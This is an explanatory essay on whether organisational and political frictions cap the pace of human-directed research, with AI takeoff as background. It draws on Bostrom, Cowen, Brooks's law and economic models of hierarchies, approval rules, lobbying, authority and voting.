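# Do organisational and political frictions limit how fast human-directed research and development can go?

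## What the claim says and what would count as a bound

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into new methods, products and treatments. Most of it happens inside organisations such as universities, companies, hospitals and government agencies, where part of the time goes into meetings, approvals, rivalries and handovers between teams. "Friction" means the time or output that research loses because people must agree, inform, persuade or wait for one another. Friction clearly exists, but it is much less clear whether it limits how fast research could go if everything else became faster.

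In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) briefly argued that organisational and political frictions do limit the speed of human-directed research and development. Pollock quotes the paragraph in full in reading notes on the book. The central claim is that "organizations operated by humans are confined to work on human timescales". On this argument, even a step change in how quickly organisations become more efficient could hardly produce anything faster than a "slow takeoff".

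### Takeoff and the argument about organisations

Takeoff is the transition from machines about as capable as a person to machines far more capable than any person. The idea goes back at least to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

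*Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his scale for how long the transition might take. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, count months as fast and years as slow, so a five-year transition is slow on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's. His claim about organisations is therefore a strong one, because it means they would take decades at best.

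In his equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). The equation is true by definition, so his argument depends on the estimates. For organisations, the effort is already vast, yet humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year, so the difficulty must be high. Some of the effort also produces no lasting gain, because circumstances change and an organisation that once worked well needs constant reform just to avoid getting worse.

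Growth in capacity would still count as "slow" even if reformers raised the rate tenfold, from 2% to 20% a year, which is a fairly extreme assumption. Capacity doubles in 35 years at 2%, while at 20% it would double in a little under four years and grow a thousandfold in about 38.

That paragraph makes two arguments of different strength. The figure of a couple of percent a year describes past attempts, and it would stop being a good guide if somebody found an easier way to improve organisations. The appeal to human timescales is meant to hold even then, because people read, talk and decide at roughly the speed they always have. But Bostrom doesn't say how long those timescales are, and the phrase is loose. People run securities exchanges, yet computers on those exchanges complete trades faster than any person could read them. How fast an organisation of people and machines can go seems to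 depend on which of its steps have to wait for a person.

Bostrom also thought that organisations could improve. *SRG 4*, an earlier post from the same reading group, lists the routes he had in mind: better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. The post also lists some large past gains, including writing, printing, currency and better governance. In the discussion below it, one reader objected that a team of people with steadily better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. Both may be right, but the original claim covers organisations that people operate, and extending it to research that people merely direct needs separate evidence.

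### Frictions and other limits

Friction has three main sources, and an ordinary research project will usually contain all of them.

- Individual irrationality: a laboratory head keeps a failing project going for another year because she has already spent three years on it.
- Group dynamics and politics: a junior chemist knows that a test is unreliable and keeps quiet in the meeting, because the head of department chose the test. Influence activity, the effort people spend on swaying an organisation's decisions in their own favour, belongs here too.
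- Coordination cost, the effort of dividing work, sharing information and fitting results together: a statistician waits ten days for a data file, finds that the laboratory recorded doses in a different unit, and spends another week sorting it out with them.

The three sources of friction call for different remedies, and removing one may leave the other two largely unchanged. Bostrom remarks, in a passage that Pollock also quotes, that complete uniformity of purpose is nearly impossible in a large human group. He contrasts this with a "copy clan", a set of identical or almost identical programs that share one goal. A clan would avoid most politics, but it would still have to divide up its work and merge the results, and every copy would share any bad habit of judgement in the original program.

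Some limits on research don't depend on agreement between people. Some experiments take a fixed time, because cells divide at their own rate or patients have to be followed for five years. Equipment and money can be scarce. Ideas can also become harder to find once researchers have made the easy discoveries in a field. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would quickly hold it back. If those processes are physical, better-run organisations would not help either.

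Critics often do not separate limits set by nature from limits set by organisations. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, calls it absurd to suppose that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to clearly superhuman results in days or hours, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. This is a fair description of past projects, but it leaves out how much of their duration came from each kind of limit. That split determines how much faster projects could go if organisational delays were reduced or removed.

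Real delays often combine friction with other limits. In a drug trial, the months spent watching patients are experiment time, while the weeks the protocol spends waiting for the ethics board are friction. A queue for a microscope is an equipment limit if the institute owns too few microscopes, but a friction if two departments cannot agree on a timetable. Frictions can also be useful. An ethics board's review delays research, but it may stop a dangerous trial.

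### Three things "bound" can mean

Suppose a chemistry group works in research cycles, in which it chooses what to try, does the work and judges the result before choosing again. A cycle takes eight weeks of laboratory work and two weeks of waiting for a committee to approve the next step, so the group completes about five a year. New instruments then halve the laboratory work to four weeks. The group's new pace depends on whether the committee's delay also changes.

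If simpler work also gets simpler review, the wait may shrink in proportion, from two weeks to one. The group then goes exactly twice as fast. This kind of friction is a drag, meaning that it divides the pace by a constant factor but sets no maximum.

The committee may instead take two weeks regardless of what it has to review. Then the cycle falls only to six weeks, and even instruments that did the laboratory work instantly could not take the group past 26 cycles a year. That is a ceiling, a pace the group cannot exceed while the friction remains, whatever else improves. Knowing that a ceiling exists is of little use without knowing how high it is. Here it is five times the original pace, which would transform most laboratories but is far less than people expecting an intelligence explosion have in mind.

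In a worse case, groups across the institute have bought the new instruments, so proposals arrive twice as often, and the committee falls behind and takes four weeks. Half the time the instruments saved is then lost. Friction that grows as research speeds up can cancel much of any improvement, and in bad cases all of it.

Before the instruments came, all three committees took two weeks out of ten. Even a careful measurement of friction at one pace therefore cannot show whether the friction is a drag or a ceiling. Much of the disagreement about whether people would hold back a faster research process stems from this limitation.

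The long record of economic growth gives a rough check on the idea of a ceiling. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 909 years in the farming era, against a characteristic doubling time of 6.3 years for industrial society. People ran the organisations in both eras, so human timescales didn't prevent growth from accelerating more than a hundredfold. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks, which is shorter than the gap between many committees' meetings. Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern, and economic growth is only a loose stand-in for the pace of research. Still, the record is evidence against a ceiling close to the pace of earlier centuries, though not for or against a higher one.

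### How much of the directing people do

Research is human-directed when people still choose the goals and approve the main steps, whoever or whatever does the work. The share of the work that people do can therefore vary a great deal.

When people do the work, friction can slow it at any point, and better tools speed up only the tasks they are used for. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google staff who spend a couple of minutes a day on web searches, about 0.5% of their working time. If Google makes searching 10% faster, its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast as before. Bostrom's remark about human timescales applies most directly when people are this involved in the work.

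When machines do the work and people approve the steps, friction occurs mostly at the approvals. The total delay depends on how long people take to read, meet and sign, and on how many approvals each cycle requires. An organisation can change both, for example by approving larger steps or by letting some proceed unless somebody objects, though doing so may or may not be wise.

Setting only the goals is the least people can do and still count as directing research. A company's board may argue for a month over which disease to work on and then hear nothing until the results come in. That argument is friction, but it delays the work once rather than in every cycle. It can happen again whenever the results make people want a different goal, which may be more often if results arrive quickly. Good's chain of machines designing better machines has no human step between one machine and the next,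 so friction between people could delay its start but would do little to slow it afterwards.

This helps to explain how careful writers can seem to hold opposite views of human slowness. In Bostrom's paragraph, the work waits for people, so the organisation moves at their pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects the work to continue without waiting, forcing decisions on society far faster than human institutions can comfortably make them and leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Hardly anyone disputes that people are slow, and which view is nearer the truth depends more on whether the work has to wait for their decisions than on how slow they are.

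### Research and adoption

The economist Tyler Cowen has made the broadest case that people will hold back an AI-driven acceleration. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in a live interview to name the specific bottlenecks, he answered, "Humans. Here they are. Bottleneck, bottleneck." In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) wrote, "Human bottlenecks become more important, the more productive is AI." When one input becomes abundant, the inputs that remain scarce determine output. He estimated at the time that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, but called the figure very much a guess.

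Most of his examples concern adoption, the spread of discoveries through the economy. He estimates that government, health care, education and the non-profit sector make up about half of the American economy, and he expects them to be slow to use AI well. Electricity took up to forty years to spread. Much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce. People who raised their children for one kind of world will resist a different one. All of this could be true while research ran many times faster than today and unused discoveries accumulated.

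Two of Cowen's points do apply to research. He argues that if AI multiplied the number of good drug ideas by ten, the rate at which the American regulator approves drugs would become the constraint. Clinical trials are both the last stage of research and a requirement for selling a drug, so this would limit both. Even so, he told Patel that a drug that might have taken twenty years could now take ten, which would double the pace with trials and regulation still in place.

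Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. He expects that people will soon be the worst performers in teams of people and AI systems. This could be as true in a laboratory as in an office. But he applies the argument only to some settings and excludes specialised calculations that a machine can do without collaborating with people, so how strongly it applies to research depends on how many steps still involve a person.

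Patel challenged him with the example of China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that it had started from an income of around $200 per person. China was largely catching up with methods that existed elsewhere, so its growth shows that adoption can sometimes be quick but is weak evidence about research in either direction.

### What each kind of evidence could settle

Formal models can show which assumptions make a delay an upper limit on the pace of research, but not whether those assumptions hold in a given laboratory. Experiments on small groups give more direct evidence. An experimenter can have some people solve a problem together and others solve it alone, then measure process loss, the gap between what a group achieves and what its members' abilities would allow. Members of such groups rarely have careers at stake, so these experiments may understate the effects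 of politics. A field experiment, which changes one practice in part of a working organisation and leaves it alone elsewhere, can measure how much delay that practice caused at the organisation's present pace.

Records of past projects cover far more cases but are harder to interpret. *Superintelligence 6* reports a quick comparison of public spending on renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of technical progress, and finds surprisingly little relationship between them. Slow institutions, slow engineering or a shortage of good ideas could each produce that pattern. Distinguishing between these causes requires records of what a project was waiting for as well as how long it took.

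Case histories, unlike averages, can show that the ordinary pace is not a ceiling, because one organisation that did comparable work five times as fast as its peers is enough to refute that claim. Such a case does not show that others could copy it, and writers tend to pick striking cases. Surveys help identify frictions by recording what researchers believe is holding them back. They are a poor measure of how much those frictions slow the work, because people may resent a short delay and no longer notice a long one.

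Companies where AI already does much of the research work offer the most direct test, because the work there has sped up while people still approve its main steps. If friction is a drag, waiting for people should take about the same share of each research cycle as before. If those companies are approaching a ceiling, that share should rise towards 100%. If friction grows with the pace of research, each wait should also last more days.

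## Models of coordination cost in teams and hierarchies

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s, and in 1975 published *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why large software projects run late. His best-known claim, Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He gave two main reasons. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people already working on it, who get less done while they teach. Team members also have to keep each other informed, and the number of pairs who need to communicate grows much faster than the number of people.

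### Brooks's law

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and fifty form 1,225. According to the entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, splitting work among n programmers brings a gain proportional to n, but the effort of coordinating and merging their work rises with the square of n.

Suppose keeping up with each colleague takes up 1% of a person's working time. The output of a team of n people, measured in people working without interruption, is then n(1 − 0.01(n − 1)). Ten people do the work of 9.1, and forty do the work of 24.4. Another ten add only 1.1, which brings output to its peak of 25.5, with everyone spending about half their time keeping up with the others. Output falls as the team grows further and reaches zero at 101 people, when nobody has any time left to work.

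The 1% is only an illustration, and the peak depends heavily on it. If the figure were 0.1%, the best team would have about 500 people and do the work of about 250.

The formula limits how many people can usefully join a team, but that doesn't by itself limit how fast the team can work. If better tools made everyone ten times as productive in the time left after communicating with colleagues, 50 people would do the work of 255 instead of 25.5. Communication would then slow the team without capping its speed. But colleagues who produce ten times as much may also have ten times as much to explain. If each link took up 10% of a person's time instead of 1%, the best team would have five or six people and do the work of only 30, so nearly all of the tenfold gain would disappear.

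Brooks's other reason, the time training takes, is easiest to see in his example of a project that has missed its first milestone. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes the end of the example, where a manager wants to add six people to the original three. Brooks leaves the calculation to the reader but predicts that the product will be worse and arrive later than if the manager had kept the three people and changed the schedule.

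This prediction doesn't follow from training alone. Suppose the three have 18 person-months of work left, which would take them six months. With no added overhead, nine people could finish in two. If training stops all work for the first month, the nine finish in three months, which misses a two-month deadline but is much sooner than six. The nine would finish later than the original three only if dividing the work again, testing it and talking about it multiplied the remaining work by more than two and a half. This could happen in a badly tangled program, but it is hardly a general rule. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

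### What a hierarchy changes

Large organisations avoid most of these links by having people report to a manager. The table compares the two arrangements for 10,000 people, with ten subordinates per manager in the hierarchy.

| | Everyone talks to everyone | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Links in total | 49,995,000 | 9,999 |
| Links per person | 9,999 | 1 for most people, up to 11 for managers |
| Longest route between two people | 1 step | 8 steps |

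If each link takes 1% of a person's time, the first arrangement is impossible. The hierarchy needs about 1,000 managers. Even if they produce nothing, the other 9,000 people each lose only 1% of their time and together do the work of 8,910. A much larger hierarchy would need about the same proportion of managers, so the working time it takes up would reduce output by about the same proportion.

The drawback of the hierarchy is delay. News from the bottom takes four steps to reach the top, and would take six in an organisation of a million people. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the organisation's size, so making the organisation ten times larger adds only one step.

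Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many managers it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. If a manager can examine one research proposal a day, a firm with a single manager needs 1,024 days to choose the best of 1,024. In Radner's fastest arrangement, many managers divide the proposals equally and read at the same time. Half of them then pass their favourite to the other half, who compare it with their own. The managers still holding proposals repeat this until one proposal remains.

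*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives the time a firm with P managers needs to decide on N proposals as N/P + log₂P days. For 1,024 proposals, 32 managers take 37 days, 256 take 12 days and 512 take 11 days. Doubling the number of managers again saves no time, because the day saved on reading is spent on an extra round of comparison.

The shape of the hierarchy also affects speed. One director whose subordinates do all the first reading needs at least 64 days, however many subordinates there are. A conventional pyramid of 255 managers, with two subordinates for each manager above the bottom level, needs 22 days, partly because its senior managers sit idle while the junior ones read. When Schulte and Grüner let managers make mistakes in comparing proposals, Radner's arrangement still does best of the three. It is the most likely to pick the best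 proposal and the least likely to pick the worst, so at least in this model, a firm does not have to give up quality to get speed.

A firm cannot eliminate delay by adding managers. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, point out that combining n items takes time at least on the order of log n, no matter how many managers share the task.

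Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, explain why a firm might accept such delays. People need time to absorb what others send them, and they absorb it faster if they specialise in one kind of information. When specialising saves more time than communicating takes, a firm benefits from having several people work together. The best networks are centralised, and managers delegate only when they are overloaded. If each manager in such a network has about the same number of subordinates, the number of levels again rises with the logarithm of the network's size. In the 1992 working paper of the same title, they point out that a firm can save a good deal by restricting who communicates with whom, which bears directly on Brooks's count of pairs.

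### When the information is changing

Radner's calculation starts with a fixed pile of proposals. In practice new information keeps arriving, and a manager reading a subordinate's report can't read anything newer at the same time. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the past five days' news. In one of their examples, conditions change so quickly that one manager should make each decision alone, even if extra managers cost nothing.

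They do not conclude that delay must limit the size of a firm, because a large firm can base a decision on a small amount of recent information instead of waiting to combine all of it. Their results are inconclusive on whether limits on information processing cap firm size. Van Zandt does find a limit in a later model of resource allocation, presented in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*. Once a hierarchy is large enough, the decisions made at the top are worth less than the top office costs to run. He also finds that the best hierarchies are smaller when conditions change faster.

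An 11-day delay in combining results matters more as research speeds up. It is minor if an experiment takes ten weeks, but longer than the experiment itself if that takes one week. A research institute could reduce the delay by using smaller hierarchies or letting junior staff decide more, but it would then make some decisions with less of the available information.

### Problems that only experts can solve

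A hierarchy can also save the time of people with rare knowledge. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys models of this kind and sorts them by what each assumes to be costly. The models by Radner and by Bolton and Dewatripont assume that handling information is costly, while Luis Garicano's 2000 model assumes that knowledge is. In Garicano's model, junior staff learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest upwards, so a few experts deal only with the hard ones.

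Suppose a laboratory runs into 1,000 problems a week. Junior chemists solve 900 of them, and specialists solve 90 of the remaining 100. The last ten go to a professor, who can handle ten a week. One professor's knowledge can then serve a fairly large group.

If new instruments let the laboratory do ten times as many experiments, it meets 10,000 problems a week. Assuming the same proportions and enough junior chemists and specialists, 100 of those problems now reach the professor, and the queue outside her office grows by 90 a week. Her time limits the work that depends on her answers. The laboratory can raise that limit by training another expert, or by making the specialists good enough to solve 99% of the problems they see, which would bring the number reaching the professor back to ten. So it matters a great deal whether better research tools help with the hard problems or only with the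 common ones.

In a model by John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom that Garicano and Prat describe, the best number of managers first rises with their ability and then falls. When managers are poor at their jobs, a firm spends less on wages by hiring few of them, and when they are very good, a few can find nearly all the available savings.

### Coordination cost and specialisation

Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that the division of labour is limited more often by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, which Adam Smith thought was the main limit. For example, historians who each studied only a few years would know those years better, but they would constantly have to consult one another because events in one short period are connected to events in the next. They can reduce the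 need to consult by choosing longer, more self-contained periods.

In Becker and Murphy's model, net output per person is B(H, n) − C(n), where n is team size. The benefit, B, rises with general knowledge, H, and with team size, because members of a larger team can each concentrate on fewer tasks. The coordination cost per person, C, also rises with team size. It comes from misunderstandings, shirking, and members holding up the work to get a larger share. Net output per person is highest at the team size where adding another specialist would raise the benefit and the coordination cost by the same amount.

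Suppose each person's gross output equals the square root of the team's size, and each person loses 0.05 units of output to coordination for every member of the team. Net output per person is then highest in a team of 100, where each person produces 10 units and loses 5 to coordination. If the loss per member halves, the best team size rises to 400, and each person produces 20 units and loses 10. Net output per person doubles, but coordination still takes half of gross output.

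With the kind of functions Becker and Murphy use to study growth, a team of the best size always loses the same share of its output to coordination, however easy coordination becomes. An institute that adopts better ways of communicating may therefore spend as much time in meetings as before, because it has used the improvement to employ more specialised people. This makes the share of time that researchers spend coordinating a poor guide to how much the need to coordinate holds them back.

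In the same example, if better techniques let people produce twice as much at any given team size and coordination costs stay the same, the best team size again grows to 400 people, and net output per person rises from 5 units to 20. If coordination costs also double, the best team size stays at 100 and net output per person only doubles, which makes the friction a drag. Coordination would be a ceiling here only if its cost quadrupled every time techniques doubled what people could produce.

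Becker and Murphy also argue that countries with lower coordination costs tend to grow faster as well as produce more. People there have more reason to acquire specialised knowledge because they can combine it more easily with what others know.

Their evidence is mostly examples, and they concede that many of these could also fit Smith's explanation. They also assume that teams reach the most efficient size, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets. The assumption is probably less accurate for a university department or government laboratory, which can stay too large or too small for years.

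### The Novelty Bottleneck model

The models so far predate AI systems that can do research work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a preprint he drafted with the AI model Claude, extends Brooks's argument to teams in which each person directs a group of AI agents. The project consists of E decisions, and n people share it. The time to finish is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

- cE/n is the work that only people can do, divided among them. They tell the agents what they want, check the output, correct errors and split the project into pieces. The effort per decision, c, depends largely on novelty, meaning the share of decisions where the agents can't tell what the people want.
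- βn is the time each person spends staying in agreement with the others, as in Brooks's argument.
- γτn is integration cost, the time it takes to fit everyone's output together. It rises with τ, the rate at which a person with agents produces work compared with a person alone.

Liang works through a project of 5,000 decisions. Without AI, he sets c, the human work per decision, at 1 and leaves out integration cost. The best team then has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that multiply each person's output by ten, c falls to 0.1, and the best team has about 18 people and finishes in 55 units, less than twice as fast.

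Most of the reduction in team size comes from the lower value of c, although he attributes it mainly to integration cost. If c fell to 0.1 and integration cost stayed at zero, the best team would shrink from 100 people to 32, and the project would take 32 units of time. Adding integration cost reduces the team to 18 and lengthens the project to 55 units. The conclusion about speed therefore depends much more on the integration term than the conclusion about team size does.

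In Liang's cases, c falls in step with the rise in τ. If this continued indefinitely, the formula would bring the time down to no less than about 45 units, so the project could go at most a little over twice its original pace. But c may stop falling, since Liang's central claim is that novel decisions always need a person. If c stayed at 0.1 while agents became ten times faster again, the best possible time would rise from 55 units to 145, which is longer than the project took with no AI.

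That can't be right for a project of fixed size, because the team has the same amount of output to integrate however quickly the agents produce it, and it could run the agents more slowly. The term makes more sense for an organisation that takes on more work as its agents improve, because the amount to integrate then grows. But a person working alone with agents has no colleagues to coordinate with, so the model gives no reason to expect the same limit on an individual's projects.

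Liang chose the parameter values as illustrations and did not estimate them from real teams. His simulations of a single person with agents check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which is different from testing them. Several of his predictions remain untested:

- The best team size falls as agents improve. Liang says this fits what people are seeing at small start-ups, but he gives no data.
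- Five engineers with the best agents can match fifty without them.
- People's total effort stays proportional to the size of a project until agents can do all of it, with nothing in between. Liang calls this his sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. An agent that learned during a project, for example, might need steadily less help.

A 2025 report by the software company Faros AI provides indirect evidence on integration cost. It covers more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Developers were writing more code with AI, but their companies saw no measurable improvement in how fast they delivered software. Integration cost could explain this result, but so could slow testing or a fixed release schedule. The tools date from roughly the first half of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

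### Does everyone need to talk to everyone?

Brooks's formula and Liang's both assume that every pair of people has to stay in touch. Without that assumption, neither cost grows with the square of the team's size. The Jargon File entry says Brooks's law is "not the whole story" and refers to the "bazaar", its name for open-source projects in which many loosely connected volunteers work on the same software.

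Organisations can reduce the number of links with a modular design, which divides the work into parts that different teams can change without consulting one another. Garicano and Prat describe a 1980 result by the economist Jacques Crémer that a firm should group its units into divisions so that dealings between divisions are as predictable as possible. The divisions can then settle those dealings in advance. For some kinds of work, however, no grouping makes them predictable.

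Grouping researchers into teams reduces the total number of communication links, but it can still overload the people who connect the teams. Suppose 1,000 researchers form 100 teams of ten. Everyone talks to their own teammates, and one representative from each team also talks to the other 99 representatives. The number of links falls from 499,500 to 9,450, but each representative has 108 of them. If each link takes 1% of a person's time, that is more than a full-time job. If the work is divided so that each team depends on only five others, a representative has 14 links and can still do some research. Dividing it this way is possible only if the work has few connections between its parts.

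Teams can also work independently and call everyone together only when somebody notices something unusual, which economists call management by exception. This works better for small teams. If each person has a 1% chance of finding something unusual each week, a team of ten meets in about one week in ten, while a team of 100 meets in nearly two weeks out of three. Faster research would produce surprises more often, so teams would have to meet more often.

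Modular design probably suits mature research better than new research. Groups that use a standard instrument or file format can rely on it without talking to the people who designed it. In a new field, nobody knows which questions depend on which, and a surprising result in one group may change what several others should do. The pairwise formula overestimates how much coordination most large organisations need, but it may be about right for a small group working on a problem that nobody knows how to divide.

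Most of these models also assume that everyone wants the same thing. Radner's managers pass on the best proposal they have found, even if it comes from a rival department. Becker and Murphy count shirking and hold-ups as coordination costs, but they include them in C(n) without modelling how they arise. In an institute whose departments compete for one budget, managers may have good reason to delay a report or leave something out, and a hierarchy would then be slower and less reliable than in these models.

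## Models of delay from politics and voting inside organisations

An organisation can decide slowly or badly even when all its members reason well. Honest reviewers make mistakes, and the rule for combining their opinions determines which mistakes affect the final decision. Members also have their own interests, so a department head may have sensible reasons to lobby, stall or vote against a change that would help the organisation as a whole. Economists have modelled these problems mostly with firms and governments in mind. Some delays in these models have benefits, such as fewer errors or protection for a minority, but others achieve very little.

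### Approvals that stop bad projects and good ones

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare hierarchies, where a project needs every reviewer's approval, with "polyarchies", where any one reviewer can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer passes a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve, 64% of good projects pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 96% of good projects pass and 51% of bad ones. The table adds other rules and shows how long a successful project waits if each review takes two weeks and the reviewers read in turn.

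| Approval needed from | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 2 weeks |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 4 weeks |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 2 or 4 weeks |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% | 4 or 6 weeks |
| All of five | 33% | 0.2% | 10 weeks |

The best rule depends on how much harm comes from approving a bad project and from rejecting a good one. If good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one when a bad project loses more than about 76% of what a good one earns. In early laboratory work, a bad idea may waste a week while a good one starts a new line of research, so a scientist should probably need only one approval. A trial of a risky drug can do much more harm, so requiring both approvals may be better there.

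Long chains of approval are hard to justify on these numbers. Out of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad projects, two approvals let through 640 good ones and 90 bad ones. Three more approvals stop 88 of those bad projects, but they also stop 312 good ones. The case for long chains is weaker still if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If they all reject the same projects, five approvals let through the same projects as one and take eight weeks longer.

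The wait is ten weeks because the five reviewers read each proposal one after another. If they all read it at once, the same projects would pass and the wait would fall to two weeks, but every proposal would need five readings. When they read in turn, the average proposal needs only about 2.4, because once one reviewer rejects it, the rest don't read it.

Mistaken rejections can also cause delay. If a scientist keeps resubmitting a good project and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, getting all five approvals takes about 20 weeks on average, compared with two and a half weeks when there is only one reviewer. Resubmission would also get more bad projects approved, so the reviewers would offer less protection against them.

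A majority rule, such as two approvals out of three, can let through more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer does, but it requires more reading. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) work out the best committee size and number of approvals to require, weighing the gains from more thorough evaluation against the extra resources it uses.

### Lobbying and rigid rules

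The reviewers in that example all want the best projects to pass, but in practice the people who know most about a proposal often have a stake in it. A group leader who wants a new microscope knows better than the director how much her group would use it. The director has to listen to her, so she has good reason to spend days making her case look stronger than it is.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, bring the cost of such influence activity into the economics of how firms organise themselves. In their theory, developed from the late 1980s, lobbying is rational for the person who does it. It can also help the organisation, because it gives the decision-maker some true information that she could not easily get elsewhere. But it takes working time, and people will spend that time whenever they think a manager might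 change her mind.

Suppose two groups at a research institute want the same room. Giving it to the group that would use it better, instead of drawing lots, is worth five working days to the institute. If each group spends eight days lobbying, the institute loses 16 days to gain at most five. The director would do better to draw lots, or to follow a fixed rule and refuse to hear arguments. She has to stick to the rule, or people will lobby for exceptions.

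Under this theory, an organisation should limit managers' discretion most tightly where a decision matters a great deal to the people affected but little to the organisation's results. Office space and job titles are plausible examples. Choosing which disease to study is different, because a bad choice could waste years and the scientists who want to work on each disease also know the most about it. Rigid rules can therefore remove a lot of minor politics from a research organisation, but they are much less suitable for its main scientific decisions. For those, a deadline for submissions may be about the strictest rule a director can safely impose.

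### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A director who knows little about a project will sensibly accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal if their interests don't conflict too badly. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the director could overrule him at any time.

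In their model, the director finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. Both probabilities depend on effort. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, the director can expect to gain

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α]

where B is the value of her preferred project and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. His work affects the choice only when she has not found the answer herself. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to do so.

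Suppose he reduces his effort exactly as she increases hers, so that e = 1 − E, and that their interests are close, with α at 0.9. If she investigates thoroughly and E is 0.8, her expected gain is 0.84B. If she is busy and E is only 0.2, her expected gain is still 0.78B, because he now does most of the investigating. With α at 0.5, the same change would cut her expected gain from 0.82B to 0.52B. She therefore loses little by leaving decisions to subordinates unless their interests differ substantially from hers.

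Aghion and Tirole conclude that it is always best for a firm to overload its managers somewhat. A manager with spare time will interfere, and her subordinates know this, so they would not believe her if she promised to spend the time on something else. They are more likely to believe that she will leave them alone if she is too busy to interfere.

This makes approval different from the expert's queue in Garicano's model, where the only person who can solve a problem has to solve it to clear it from her queue. A director can clear a queue of approvals in an afternoon by signing everything. An overloaded director who does this has less control over which projects go ahead, but the delay may be quite small.

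Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a director who can investigate a subordinate's proposed product for as long as she likes before approving it, but investigating uses up the time before a better product replaces it. The less time she has, the less she investigates, and if she has very little time or trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. So decision delay, the time between needing a decision and making it, need not stay fixed as research speeds up. But if the better product will arrive ten weeks sooner, she cuts her investigation by less than ten weeks.

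Formal authority can also discourage people from passing on information. A subordinate whose interests differ from the director's may keep quiet about something that would help her investigate, because she could use it to overrule him. If she delegates the decision to him, he no longer has this reason to keep quiet, but she loses control over the decision. Managers at the phone maker Nokia similarly held back bad news, apparently because they feared their superiors.

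Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate can start a project without waiting for approval, and the director can stop it later. Stopping it involves some loss, so she does so only when the harm from continuing is large. This suits experiments that are easy to abandon, but not those that can quickly do irreversible damage.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation inside a firm is informal. Staff who expect to be overruled may keep asking for permission they no longer need. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' real authority with questionnaires or by counting how often managers overrule them. The count needs correcting, because people don't propose projects they expect a manager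 to reject.

### How many people should have to agree

Many research decisions need the consent of people who don't report to one another, such as the heads of several departments or the partners in a joint project. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask how large a share of a group should have to agree before it acts. They write about governments, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to research decisions.

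A voting rule determines how much harm others can do to a member by outvoting her, and how much time and effort it takes to reach agreement. As the required share of votes rises, the potential harm falls, reaching zero under unanimity because she can block anything that would hurt her. The time and effort needed increase with the required share, and climb steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

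Agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity because nobody is replaceable. If 16 of an institute's 20 group leaders have to accept a common data format, the institute can ignore one who demands a new technician in return for her vote. If all 20 have to accept it, each is a veto point (a person whose refusal stops the decision) and can hold out for most of the benefit.

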